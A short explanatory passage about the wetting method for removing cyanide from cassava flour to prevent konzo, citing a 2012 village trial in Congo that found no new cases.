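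Researchers have combined the two approaches to prevent konzo. Chemists who understood how cassava releases cyanide developed a simple extra step. The cook mixes the flour with water, spreads it in a thin layer and leaves it for a few hours so that the cyanide gas escapes. In 2012, Banea and colleagues reported a trial of this method in a Congolese village that had suffered many cases of konzo. The women who adopted it still made their traditional porridge, and the researchers found no new cases during the trial.
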